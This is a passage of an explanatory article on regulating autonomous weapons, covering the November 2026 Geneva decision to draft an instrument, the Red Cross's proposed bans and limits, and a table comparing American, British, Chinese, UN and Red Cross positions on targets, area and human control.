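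Hassen argues for binding rules from the viewpoint of countries that import most of their weapons. She compares autonomous weapons to cluster munitions, which foreign companies made and which did lasting harm to African civilians. The UN Human Rights Office counted more than 1,630 civilians killed by drones in Sudan between January and October 2026. These deaths show how widely armed drones have spread, though Hassen accepts that they don't show that any drone chose its own target. An importing government may know little about the software inside the drones it buys. She wants buyers to make suppliers disclose targeting functions and test results, and to reassess a weapon whenever its software changes. A government could write both requirements into its next contract without waiting for the Geneva talks to produce binding rules.

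### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The convention's group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons for years and has agreed on more than the vote suggests. In its 2023 report, adopted by consensus, the group advises states to limit the types of target, duration, area and scale of an operation "when necessary", and to train operators. The experts addressed human control and limits on target, time and area again in a further text in September 2026. The hardest question was what legal force such a text should have.

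The convention's members took it up at a five-day conference that ended early on 21 November. They agreed that the experts should spend two years developing an instrument, according to A News. The experts will also recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

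Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference hadn't given a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. After more than ten years of discussion, states have for the first time agreed to draft something specific, but a state that opposes a treaty gave up very little by agreeing, because in 2028 it can still insist that the instrument be a set of recommendations.

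Until then, the decision changes nothing for a commander, and existing law still applies. That law includes Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires the protocol's member states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The United States isn't a party to the protocol, but it carries out its own legal reviews.

### What the Red Cross would ban

The ICRC proposes two bans. One would cover autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand or predict, and the other would cover those that are designed or used to apply force against people. In its 2021 position paper it also proposed limits for the remaining weapons:

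- on targets, for example by allowing only objects that are military by nature;
- on how long, how widely and on what scale the weapon operates;
- on the situation, for example by using it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
- on the human role, so that people can supervise the weapon, step in and switch it off in time.

The first ban needs a standard for predictability that doesn't yet exist. A weapon that hunts radars using a short list of signals is fairly predictable over an empty plateau but much less so near an airport, so a regulator would have to decide whether the ban applied to the weapon or to the place. The second ban is clearer. It would have prohibited the reported order near Bakhmut to destroy everything in an area, since "everything" included soldiers on foot. It would not necessarily cover a drone trained to hit propane tanks, even if customers were standing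 beside them. The treaty would need the limit on targets to prohibit that, because a propane tank at a city petrol station isn't military by nature.

The table compares the limits in each text. Only the American and British texts are policies that a government currently applies to its own forces.

| Text | Target | Time and area | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| American directive, 2023 | No general limit; senior review considers the intended targets | Required, with no maximum | "Appropriate" judgement |
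| British policy, 2022 | Depends on the context | Depends on the context | "Context-appropriate" involvement, live or through limits set in advance |
| Chinese paper, 2022 | Rejects weapons that kill regardless of target, if they have the other four features too | None specified | People can suspend an acceptable weapon at any time |
| UN experts' report, 2023 | Limits when necessary | Limits when necessary | Enough control to comply with the law; training |
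| Red Cross proposal, 2021 | No people; only objects that are military by nature | Strict limits, and no civilians nearby | Supervision, with time to step in and switch off |

All five texts leave room for some attacks without individual approval. They differ most over weapons that nobody can contact. The order at the river limits the drone to a narrow target profile, one square and a 40-minute window, so it could pass under the American directive once the three officials had approved the drone. It would probably fail the Red Cross test, because the square contains a village and a hospital and because nobody can switch the drone off after the link fails. The commander could fix the first problem by drawing a smaller area with no civilians in it. To fix the second, she would need a link that survives jamming or a drone that stops attacking when it loses contact.
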